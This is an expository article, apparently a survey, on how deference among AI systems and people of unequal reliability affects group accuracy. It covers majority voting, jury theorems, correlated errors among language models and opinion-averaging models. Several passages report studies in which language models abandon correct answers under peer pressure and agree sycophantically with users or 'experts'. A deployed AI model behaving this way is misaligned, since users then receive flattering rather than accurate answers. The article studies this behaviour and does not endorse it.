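# Deference among AI systems of unequal reliability and its effect on group accuracy

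## What the question asks and how group accuracy is measured

Deference means moving one's answer towards someone else's because they gave it, without new reasons to do so. A chatbot may withdraw a correct answer when its user objects, and language models that can read one another's answers tend to move towards the majority's. Developers can make a system more or less deferential through training or a line in its instructions. Deferring helps when the other party is more likely to be right. But group members who copy stop checking one another, so a single mistake can collect several votes. Whether a rule of deference makes a group more or less accurate is an old problem in voting theory, and it now matters in practice because language models often work in teams.

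### Three systems and a vote

Suppose three AI systems answer yes-no questions by majority vote. One is right 90% of the time on its own, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is right if all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), if the strong system and exactly one weak system are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), or if both weak systems are right and the strong one is wrong (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036). The probability that the vote is right is the sum of these, 0.792.

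Now suppose one system copies another. Two of the three votes are then always identical, so the copied system decides every question and the third system's vote has no effect. If a weak system copies the strong one, the group's accuracy is 0.90. If the strong system copies a weak one, or one weak system copies the other, it is 0.60. If the copier and the copied system are chosen at random, the expected accuracy is 0.70, the average of the three reliabilities.

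If three systems are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If any one of them copies another, group accuracy falls to 70%, because the group loses an independent vote without gaining a more reliable one. Which system defers therefore matters only when their reliabilities differ.

All three systems can also defer by adopting the result of their vote. In the unequal group, this leaves group accuracy at 0.792 because the majority answer stays the same. Individual accuracy changes, rising from 0.6 to 0.792 for the weak systems and dropping from 0.9 to 0.792 for the strong one.

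| Arrangement | Strong system's final answer | Weak systems' final answers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defers | 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.792 |
| A weak system copies the strong one | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The strong system copies a weak one | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One weak system copies the other | 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All three adopt the majority | 0.792 | 0.792 and 0.792 | 0.792 |

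The fourth row is the one to look at twice. Every member is exactly as accurate as it was when nobody deferred, and the group has lost 19 points. Individual accuracy, how often a member's final answer is right, and group accuracy, how often the group's final answer is right, are different quantities, and they can move in opposite directions. (Where the answers are numerical estimates, group accuracy means how small the group's expected error is.)

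Communication can also make people more accurate individually but less accurate as a group. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, put 250 students into groups of five to judge whether political and general-knowledge statements were true. On easy statements, chatting before the vote raised the share of correct individual votes from 0.77 to 0.81 but lowered the share of correct group decisions from 0.92 to 0.83. On hard statements, where most people started out wrong, chatting doubled group accuracy from 0.22 to 0.44. The students exchanged facts and arguments as well as opinions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of deference. Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018), in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, also found that communication could improve individual accuracy while reducing group accuracy. They simulated networks of voters and gave each voter a "shadow"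 who received the same evidence but talked to nobody. The voters who communicated were individually more accurate than their shadows, but their majority vote was less accurate, by almost 20 points where the evidence was weakest. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis*, argue more generally that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones, so advice for individuals does not carry over to groups, or the reverse.

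A member's *reliability* is the probability that it answers the kind of question being asked correctly when it answers alone. Its *own judgement* is the answer it reaches before it sees anyone else's. A *deference policy* is a rule for when, to whom and how far a member defers. A *uniform policy* gives every member the same rule whatever its reliability, as when all three systems adopt the majority's answer. Members who follow the policy are *adopters*, and a *holdout* is a member that keeps its own judgement whatever the others say. The second row of the table has one adopter and two holdouts, and which system is the adopter matters a good deal.

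### What counts as deference

A system defers when it changes its answer only because other systems gave a different one, such as switching to "no" because all the others answered "no". A system that reads a proof, finds a mistake in its own work and corrects it has not deferred, because its reason for changing doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

The distinction is clear in principle but hard to find in data, partly because language models also change their answers without any outside influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 4,900 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: without seeing the others' responses, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. In the first condition,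 37% of the answers changed. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer when the copy saw only the others' answers, which is deference in the strict sense. Another 487 switched only when the copy also saw the reasoning.

Changes the copies made after reading each other's reasoning were less likely to correct a mistake than changes made after seeing only bare answers. Of the 487 changes made on reasoning, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 introduced one, while the 960 changes made on bare answers included 349 corrections and 295 new mistakes. On the questions in dispute, individual accuracy was 42.17% when the copies reconsidered alone and 45.87% when they read each other's reasoning. Yet over all 4,900 questions the majority vote scored 77.35% either way, with 107 questions gained and 107 lost.

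A model's own explanation is also not enough to establish which kind of change took place. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made models answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 65.4% of the changes that followed a peer's message were already present at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes it made when reconsidering alone. The reasoning it then wrote mostly elaborated on a choice it had already made. Reading the peers' reasoning still influenced the models more than reading only their answers.

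Researchers usually measure deference as *conformity*, the rate at which a model switches from its own answer to the one its peers give, whatever the cause. In the standard procedure, which *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) follows, a model answers alone and then answers again after being told that several peers unanimously chose a different answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, instead inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer. Six small open models then abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked to double-check. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of expert professors raised the rate from 66.5% to 79.4%, while attributing it to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered it to 57.4%. Much of the conformity measured in such tests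 is therefore a response to repeated text, with deference to a source adding to the effect. The cause makes little difference to group accuracy, since a mistake loses the group as many correct votes whether it spreads through repetition or deference. It matters more for reducing conformity, because hiding who gave each answer will not remove the effect of repetition.

An assessment of conformity to wrong peers must also consider how a system responds to correction. *Resistance* is keeping a right answer under pressure, and *receptivity* is giving up a wrong answer when corrected. A system that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and no receptivity.

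It also matters whether a system defers to a user, a majority, or a named expert or model. Agreement that aims to please the other party, whether or not that party is likely to be right, is *sycophancy*. Researchers have mostly studied it in chatbots facing users, but it also occurs in debates between models. Other studies look at how models respond to a group's size or a source's reputation. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, kept the group size fixed and changed the label, telling four models that nine friends, nine experts or nine other language models had all given a certain answer. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed wrong experts 36.5% of the time and wrong language models 16.0% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. The answers were right half the time under every label, so the word "expert" carried no information and trusting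 it more did not help. In practice, size and reputation often coincide, as when a panel's senior member is in the majority, so *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varies both at once. It also counts harmful and beneficial changes separately.

### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

The classical argument for letting everyone vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it two conditions. The first is competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The second is independence: whether one voter is right does not change the probability that any other voter is right. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. If each system is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right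 with probability 0.784 in a group of three, 0.837 in a group of five and 0.922 in a group of eleven. Without equal competence, a larger group can be less accurate than a smaller one. For example, a system at 0.9 is more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two systems at 0.6.

Copying breaks the independence condition, but voters who never copy each other also tend to be wrong together if they share evidence, a way of thinking or a noisy room. *Error correlation* is the degree to which members are wrong on the same questions. Language models have a lot in common, and their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more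 often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Batra and colleagues compared debates, in which three copies of a model exchange answers over several rounds, with the same copies reconsidering alone. Debate made unanimous wrong answers more common by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and over longer debates the three votes came to be worth roughly one independent vote.

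### Two baselines

A deferring group's accuracy means little without a baseline. One natural baseline is the *independent vote*, a majority vote over the members' own judgements, which shows how accurate the group would have been if nobody had deferred. "Independent" here means only that the members did not see each other's answers; their errors may still be correlated. The other is the *best member*, the system with the highest reliability over the whole set of questions, which shows how accurate the answers would be if that system were used alone.

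A result can beat one of these and lose to the other. If one weak system in the unequal group copies the strong one on a random half of the questions, group accuracy is 0.846, halfway between the independent vote's 0.792 and the best member's 0.90. If one of the three equal systems copies another on half the questions, the group scores 0.742, which is better than the best member's 0.70 but worse than the independent vote's 0.784. Reporting only the favorable comparison could make either policy look like a success.

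In the unequal group, the vote is less accurate than the best member because the two weak systems outvote the strong one more often when it is right (harm) than when it is wrong (rescue). Harm has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and rescue has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Harm is therefore four times as common, and the vote's accuracy is 0.108 lower than the best member's. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found a similar pattern in real models. Across every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models, harm was about 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as rescue, depending on the test. The vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, where a model must combine facts from several documents.

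Larger groups can also score below their best member. A vote of fifteen models on Colombian law scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best of them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, twelve models together scored 88.0%, while the best one alone scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding models to a pool often makes the result less accurate than the top model's own. Voting is still useful when the alternative is picking a member blindly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), five-model groups that took the most common answer were right on 78.1% of questions, compared with 65.5% for their average member and 84.7% for their best.

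If errors are independent and reliabilities are known, the most accurate voting rule gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's reliability. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes the proof. The system at 0.9 then has a weight of 2.20 and each system at 0.6 a weight of 0.41, so it would take six of the weaker systems in agreement to outweigh the stronger one. In the three-system group, the best rule is therefore to follow the strong system, provided "yes" and "no" are equally likely to begin with. No rule can reach an accuracy above 0.90 with these three answers, which is what the strong system achieves alone. One member, one vote also reaches 0.90 if a weak system copies the strong one, because their two votes form a majority.

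More sophisticated schemes also have an upper limit on accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a group that must give one of its members' answers fails whenever all of them fail. All three systems fail together on 1.6% of questions, and 67 current models all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate. Below the limit, the difficulty is knowing which member to believe on a given question. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian items, but the vote could not identify which.

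The best member is also an imperfect baseline, because someone has to know which member it is. Researchers often pick it after scoring the answers, which makes it look stronger than any choice made in advance. When Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, the vote beat that member more often, but still in only 16.15%, 12.81% and 3.42% of trios on the three tests.

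## A group that copies its most reliable member

A group that knows which of its members is most reliable can still do worse by copying that member. Mattias Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* illustrates this with a quiz show in which two teams of 99 answer yes-no questions. Each team's captain, its most reliable member, writes down an answer first. The other 98 members see it and then vote, and the majority's answer counts as the team's. On one team, the Humbleteers, everyone trusts the captain more than themselves and votes as the captain did. On the other, the Intransigents, everyone ignores the captain. The two captains are equally reliable, and the ordinary members of one team are as reliable as those of the other.

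The Humbleteers cast 99 identical votes, so they are exactly as accurate as their captain, who is also their best member. The Intransigents hold an independent vote. They are right if the captain and at least 49 of the other 98 are right, or if the captain is wrong and at least 50 of the others are right. With a captain at 80% and members at 60%, at least 49 members are right with probability 0.982 and at least 50 with probability 0.971. The Intransigents' accuracy is then

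0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.971 ≈ 0.98,

against 0.80 for the Humbleteers. With a captain at 90% and members at 55%, the same two probabilities are 0.863 and 0.814, and the result is

0.9 × 0.863 + 0.1 × 0.814 ≈ 0.86,

against 0.90 for the Humbleteers.

The captain's vote matters to the Intransigents only when the other members split 49 to 49, which happens on about 1% of questions in the first case and 5% in the second. Their accuracy therefore barely depends on the captain: with members at 55%, it rises only from 84% to 86% as the captain's reliability goes from 55% to 100%. The Humbleteers' accuracy rises with the captain's, and overtakes the Intransigents' when the captain's reliability reaches about 86%. If the captain stays at 80% and the members' reliability varies, the two teams are equally accurate when the members are near 54%, and copying the captain works better below that.

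Skipper compares two teams. In the first, the Humbleteers, everyone copies the captain, which discards what 98 people know. In the second, the Intransigents, nobody copies, so the captain gets only one vote despite being a much better judge than the rest. A third option is to let only some members copy the captain.

| Members who copy the captain | Captain 80%, members 60% | Captain 90%, members 55% |
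|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 49 or more | 80% | 90% |

Ten copiers give the captain's answer eleven votes. Under the log-odds weights for independent voters, a captain at 90% should count about as much as eleven members at 55%, so ten copiers are about right. A captain at 80% should count only as much as three or four members at 60%, so eleven votes are too many. Once 49 members copy, the captain's answer has 50 of the 99 votes and always wins. In the right-hand column, copying the captain is good for the team when ten members do it and less good when all 98 do, even though the 98 are equally reliable and have the same reason to trust the captain.

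### Believing the captain and voting otherwise

Skipper's remedy is to separate what members believe from how they vote. A Humbleteer who sees the captain's answer should believe it, because it is more likely to be right than their own, but should still vote for the answer they would have given without seeing it. If the captain is right 80% of the time and members on their own are right 60% of the time, this makes the members' beliefs right 80% of the time and the team's answer right 98% of the time.

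The remedy works only if members still know what their own judgement was. A team of AI systems can easily meet this condition by recording every answer before any system sees another's.

Advising members to vote their own judgement is still wrong when the captain is 90% accurate and the members are 55% accurate, because it lowers the team's accuracy from 90% to 86%. Skipper therefore looks for a rule about which testimony a voter should set aside, and rejects three simple ones. The first, setting aside all testimony, would be a mistake if each member had a separate, highly reliable adviser outside the team, because listening to these advisers would improve every vote without linking any of them. The second, setting aside only the testimony of fellow voters, fails if all the members consult the same outside adviser, since they would again vote as a bloc. The third, setting aside everything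 that reduces independence, is too strict because a small loss of independence can bring a large gain in reliability.

Skipper supports the last point with an example of 100 voters, each right 55% of the time, who are divided into 50 pairs. Each pair has its own adviser, who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, there is about an 82% chance that at least 51 of them are right. If they follow the advisers, the two members of each pair always vote alike, so the group has only 50 independent votes, but each is right 90% of the time. Skipper puts the group's accuracy at 99.9%, and the exact value is higher.

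Skipper concludes that voters should set testimony aside if and only if the harm from lost independence outweighs the benefit from more reliable votes. This rule gives the right answer in all of these cases, but it is hard for a single voter to apply. The voter needs to know how reliable everyone is and how many others will follow the same source, because the effect of one more copier depends on how many there already are. Skipper concedes that real groups may find the balance much harder to judge than his examples suggest.

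### Does following a leader destroy independence?

Voting theorists had already argued about a similar problem, in which many voters follow the same opinion leader. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a result of Owen's called "Think for Yourself, John". In it, voters copy a leader with a fixed probability and otherwise use their own judgement. The leader is no more reliable than they are. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) develops the version that later work builds on.

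In this model, even a little copying can stop a group from becoming more accurate as it grows. Suppose everyone's reliability is 60% and each voter copies the leader 20% of the time. A voter is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 when the leader is right, but only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when the leader is wrong. The majority of a large group is therefore right exactly when the leader is, and group accuracy stays at 60% however many voters join. The jury theorem still holds only if voters are right more than half the time even when the leader is wrong. If they copy with probability c and have reliability p, this means (1 − c)p > 1/2, or c < 1 − 1/(2p). At 60% reliability, voters must copy the leader less than one time in six.

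This condition does not depend on the leader's reliability. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version, for voters of differing reliability and more than two possible answers, and its limit on copying does not depend on the leader's reliability either. Even a leader who is right 99% of the time can therefore make the jury theorem fail, and voters have more reason to copy such a leader often. The theorem fails only in the sense that the group's accuracy no longer approaches 100% as the group grows. A group of weak voters may still gain from copying that leader, even if its accuracy then levels off at 99%. In the quiz show, if every member copies the captain at random one time in five, the team with the 80% captain drops from 98% to 86%, while the team with the 90% captain rises from 86% to 91%.

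Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that two voters can satisfy the jury theorem's independence condition even if both tend to follow the same leader. In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80% of the time and does not vote. Each of the two voters is right 60% of the time and agrees with the leader 60% of the time.

| | Both voters right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
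|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability that both voters are right is 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which equals 0.6 × 0.6, so their votes are independent. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right 55% of the time. Deference raises each voter's reliability from 55% to 60% and keeps the votes independent, so a group of these voters should also be more accurate.

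These voters must have some ability to tell when the leader is wrong. Estlund shows that independence requires voters to be right at least as often as they agree with the leader (when all the rates are above one half), which here means at least 60% of the time. Someone who agreed with the leader on a random 60% of questions would be right only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. In the example, the voters agree with the leader on 62.5% of the questions the leader gets right and on 50% of those the leader gets wrong.

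The example also needs the voters' errors to offset each other in an odd way. When the leader is right, the two voters are both right less often than they would be by chance (32.5% of the time instead of 39%). This is possible with two voters but not with a large electorate. Among n independent voters at 60%, the share who are right has a variance of 0.24/n, which shrinks as the group grows. Yet the average share is 62.5% when the leader is right and 50% when the leader is wrong, and that difference alone contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.125² = 0.0025. With more than 96 such voters, 0.24/n is less than 0.0025, so the voters cannot be independent of one another and also have these averages. Estlund offers a second example in which the votes are meant to be independent both when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong, but its numbers are slightly off. When the leader is wrong,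 both voters are right 23.75% of the time, but independence requires 25%.

Estlund's practical conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If 99 voters follow the leader as selectively as in the example, but their errors are otherwise unrelated, their majority is right just under 90% of the time. That is less than the 98% they would reach if they were independent and each right 60% of the time, but more than the 84% they would reach if they ignored the leader and were each right 55% of the time.

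The disagreement is about when voters copy the leader. The pessimistic results assume that voters copy at a fixed rate whether or not the leader is right. Estlund assumes that they copy more often when the leader is right and that their remaining errors cancel out. His first assumption is plausible for voters who know something about the subject and is enough for deference to help, while the second is needed only for full independence.

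Pivato (2017) shows in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule approaches perfect accuracy in a large population if the average covariance between voters (roughly, how far their errors move together) falls towards zero as the population grows. This condition covers many kinds of influence, and deliberation can satisfy it if no individual has too much influence. Pivato also recounts Dietrich and List's result that voters who all rely on a small set of fallible sources cannot be more reliable as a group than those sources.

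### How much independence language models have to lose

The Intransigents reach 98% because their members' errors are unrelated. Language models start with much less independence. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of voting among models that read images and text, explains a standard formula by which n voters with an average error correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at a correlation of 0.25, no number of models is worth more than four independent votes.

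Recent measurements are at or above that level. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge claims as true or false and found a correlation of 0.25 between two models' acceptance of the same false claims. Chen measured 0.38 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro among 15 models, including leading ones from early and mid-2026. The figure was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates.

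| Source | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims | 0.25 | 15 models ≈ 3.3 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 15 models ≈ 2.4 |
| Chen | Mix of easier tests | 0.46 | 15 models ≈ 2.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 30 answers ≈ 1.65 |

These correlations come from different tasks and different ways of counting errors, so their exact order means little. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. For numerical estimates, averaging the answers of a real team of thirty agents reduced the error by a median of only 1.0% to 2.1% across four data sets, whereas thirty unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 57% to 85%.

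Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Chen's data, the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.40 for models from the same family and 0.38 for models from different families. On the easier mix, it was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample of 349 open models, where sharing a developer or a base architecture made two models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. They also found matching pairs with no known connection, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models still tended to share wrong answers after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar size, which suggests that models' errors become less independent as the models improve.

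Choosing models for their differences gives small gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares groups selected for diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups voted for the correct answer more often on nine of ten tests, but the gain was 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 on TruthfulQA. On the tenth, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. They also gave 4.3 fewer wrong ones, because they more often failed to settle on an answer.

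### The quiz show with correlated members

Skipper's first case, with a captain at 80% and members at 60%, comes out differently once the members' errors have a correlation of 0.25. The result depends on how the correlation arises. One possibility is that some questions are harder than others for everybody, so that all the members' chances of being right rise and fall together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* contains a formula for this situation, based on the normal distribution. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches

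Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where p is each member's reliability, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the members' underlying scores, before these become right or wrong answers. For members at 60%, a correlation of 0.25 between errors corresponds to r ≈ 0.39. The limit is then Φ(0.253 / 0.623) ≈ 0.66, and a team of 99 is already there. The Intransigents fall from 98% to 66% while the Humbleteers stay at 80%, so copying the captain now wins easily. In fact, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough to bring the two teams level.

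The members could also be all right or all wrong together on some questions. Suppose that all 98 members give the same answer on a quarter of the questions, that this answer is right 60% of the time, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Any two members again have an error correlation of 0.25. But the Intransigents' accuracy is now 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.98 ≈ 0.885, and ignoring the captain is still the better policy.

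Real models seem to have both shared difficulty and shared blind spots. A statistical model of shared difficulty that Chen fitted to 67 language models predicted that all of them would fail together on about 2% of competition mathematics problems. The actual rate was 5.2%, which suggests that all of them also share some blind spots. The average correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to decide whether a team of models should copy its best member. The team's developers would have to compare the accuracy of the vote with that of the best member on questions whose answers they know.

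Skipper's advice about outside advisers holds up better. If the 50 advisers at 90% also have an error correlation of 0.25 because they find the same questions hard, the voters who follow them are right about 96% of the time. Voters at 55% with the same correlation who rely on their own judgement are right only about 57% of the time. Correlation removes most of the accuracy that a large number of weak votes can add, so a more reliable source is worth following in more cases than Skipper's original figures suggest.

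## Opinion averaging when some members hold firm

A member can defer completely by copying another's answer, but members can also move part of the way towards each other. The group's answer then depends on how far each one moves. Alex Worsnip's *Compromising with the Uncompromising* (2023) is about a disagreement in which only one side moves, a problem he calls asymmetric compliance.

In Worsnip's case, as Joshi recounts it in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, two political groups disagree. The Twisters treat the disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong and moderate their views, while the Stickers don't. Suppose each group has half the voters, the final policy is the average of what voters ask for, and the Twisters want to spend 70 while the Stickers want to spend 30. If nobody moderates, the policy is 50. If the Twisters come down to 60 and the Stickers go up to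 40, it is still 50. If only the Twisters move, it is 45, and if they move a little further each time they face the disagreement, it ends at the Stickers' 30.

The Twisters have a good reason to moderate. In Joshi's example, someone who is right 90% of the time disagrees with someone who is right 60% of the time, and should now be only 86% confident because the disagreement is evidence against their view. But if the Twisters vote for what they now believe, they reward the Stickers for ignoring the same kind of evidence, and if they vote for what they used to believe, they are being insincere.

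Worsnip's main complaint is that the shift towards the Stickers is unfair to the Twisters. Joshi adds that it may also make the outcome less accurate, because the outcome no longer reflects everything the voters know. The shift makes the outcome worse if the two groups are equally reliable, but can improve it if the Stickers are more reliable. Stubbornness is a poor guide to reliability, since an expert and a crank may both refuse to change their minds.

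Worsnip proposes that people vote according to their "personal take", their own assessment of the evidence they had before they learned of the disagreement. They can still believe something more moderate. This is close to Skipper's advice to vote one's own judgement. In the example, voting this way brings the result back to 50.

Joshi replies that the remedy fails when the two sides gather evidence differently. Suppose each group has read only its own newspapers, and the full evidence supports spending 50. The Twisters then read the other side's papers too, and their personal take becomes 50, while the Stickers read nothing new. If the Twisters vote for their personal take, the result is 40. If they hadn't read the other side's papers, the two groups' errors would have cancelled out and the result would have been 50. The extra reading makes the Twisters more accurate but the group less accurate.

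A rule about deference can't prevent this, because the Twisters changed their minds in response to new evidence and didn't defer to anyone. The loss of accuracy depends on the groups starting on opposite sides of the truth and on the policy being an average. If the Twisters had been in the majority and the policy had been decided by majority vote, 50 would have won and their reading would have helped. Joshi assumes only that people who look at new evidence will rarely end up exactly where they started, not that the truth lies in the middle.

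### Two members who average

Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of opinion averaging shows how much influence a member gains by holding firm. In each round, every member replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own estimate and the others'. With two members, whose estimates are x and y, the first moves a fraction a of the way towards the second, and the second moves a fraction b of the way towards the first:

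new x = x + a(y − x)

new y = y + b(x − y)

A member with a fraction of 0 is a holdout, and one with a fraction of 1 adopts the other's estimate completely. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* uses the same rule for people who speak one at a time.

To find where the two members settle, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The first estimate's change contributes ab(y − x) and the second's contributes ab(x − y), so the changes cancel and bx + ay has the same value after every round. Meanwhile, each round multiplies the gap between the estimates by 1 − a − b, which closes it as long as a + b is more than 0 and less than 2. If z is the estimate on which they finally agree, then bz + az must equal the original bx + ay. Therefore

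z = (bx + ay) / (a + b).

For example, suppose the estimates are 10 and 20, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. After one round they are 11 and 17, after two they are 11.6 and 15.2, and they converge to (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20) / 0.4 = 12.5. The first member's estimate gets b / (a + b), or 75%, of the weight in the result because that member moves only a third as far as the second each round.

Suppose both members' estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, with an error variance (expected squared error) of 1 for x and 4 for y. If the first member's share is w, the result has an error variance of w² + 4(1 − w)².

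- If both defer at the same rate, w is 0.5 and the error variance is 1.25.
- If only the unreliable member defers, w is 1 and the error variance is 1.
- If only the reliable member defers, w is 0 and the error variance is 4.
- If the unreliable member moves four times as fast as the reliable one, w is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.8, the lowest possible.

For numerical judgements, the equivalent of an independent vote is the plain average of the members' own judgements, which also has an error variance of 1.25. A uniform policy therefore leaves this group exactly as accurate as it would be without deference. The group is more accurate than the plain average whenever the unreliable member moves faster than the reliable one. It is more accurate than its best member if the unreliable one moves more than one and a half times as fast and the reliable one still moves a little.

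Only the ratio of a to b affects where the members settle. Halving both a and b just makes them settle more slowly. If the group stops early, the sizes of a and b also matter. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, which is the best ratio, the average of the two estimates after one round gives the reliable member a share of only 0.65. The error variance of that average is 0.91, compared with 0.8 once the members settle.

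Correlated errors strengthen the case for holding firm. If the two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reliable member cannot reduce its error variance below 1 by moving toward the other. At 0.59, the correlation that *Shared Item-Level Error* reported for small language models, equal deference would raise the pair's error variance to 1.84.

### Larger groups and holdouts

The same reasoning works for a larger group in which each member moves some fraction of the way towards the group's current average. If each member's estimate is divided by its fraction, the sum of the results never changes. This is because each member's term changes in each round by the difference between the group's average and that member's estimate, and these differences sum to zero. Each member's influence on the final answer is therefore inversely proportional to its fraction. If the members' errors are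 independent, the best policy is for each member's fraction to be proportional to its error variance.

The table compares the pair above with a group of ten that has one reliable member (error variance 1) and nine unreliable ones (error variance 4 each).

| Who defers | Error variance, pair | Error variance, group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the group averages its own judgements | 1.25 | 0.37 |
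| Everyone, at the same rate | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| Only the unreliable members | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the reliable member | 4.00 | 0.44 |
| Everyone, with unreliable members four times as fast | 0.80 | 0.31 |

In the pair, having only the unreliable member defer is better than having both defer equally. In the group of ten, having only the unreliable members defer is the worst policy in the table. The reliable member never moves, so everyone else ends up at its estimate and the group loses nine judgements that were poor individually but valuable together. With these variances, the two policies are equally good in a group of three, and equal deference is better in any larger group with only one reliable member.

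A single holdout determines the group's final answer, however many adopters there are and however slowly they move, because the adopters keep moving until they reach the holdout's answer. If several holdouts disagree, the adopters settle at the holdouts' average, and their own judgements have no lasting effect. With two holdouts in a group of 100 equally reliable members, the final answer is as accurate as the average of two members' judgements, so its error variance is 50 times that of the average of all 100.

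Daron Acemoglu and co-authors analysed a version in which members meet in random pairs and some are "stubborn agents" who never change their opinion. If the stubborn agents disagree with each other, everyone else's opinions fluctuate indefinitely. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied large networks without stubborn agents. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* summarises their finding that averaging can lead a large group to an accurate consensus if no member has excessive influence, such as the member at the hub of a wheel-shaped network. The same paper objects that real social networks usually have such hubs.

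Adopters can preserve their own judgements by continuing to give them some weight. If every adopter's new estimate in each round is 90% the group's current average and 10% its own initial estimate, a single holdout in a group of 100 has a weight of about 9% in the group's final average, compared with 100% when adopters give their initial estimates no continuing weight.

DeGroot's model may also exaggerate how much one holdout would influence people. It assumes that people move towards an average, which a single extreme estimate can shift a long way. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* models people as following popular opinions instead. In that case, a lone holdout far from everyone else would attract few followers.

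### Experiments with human estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, which seems to show that even mild social influence is harmful. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the average of the group's last answers, or everyone's answers.

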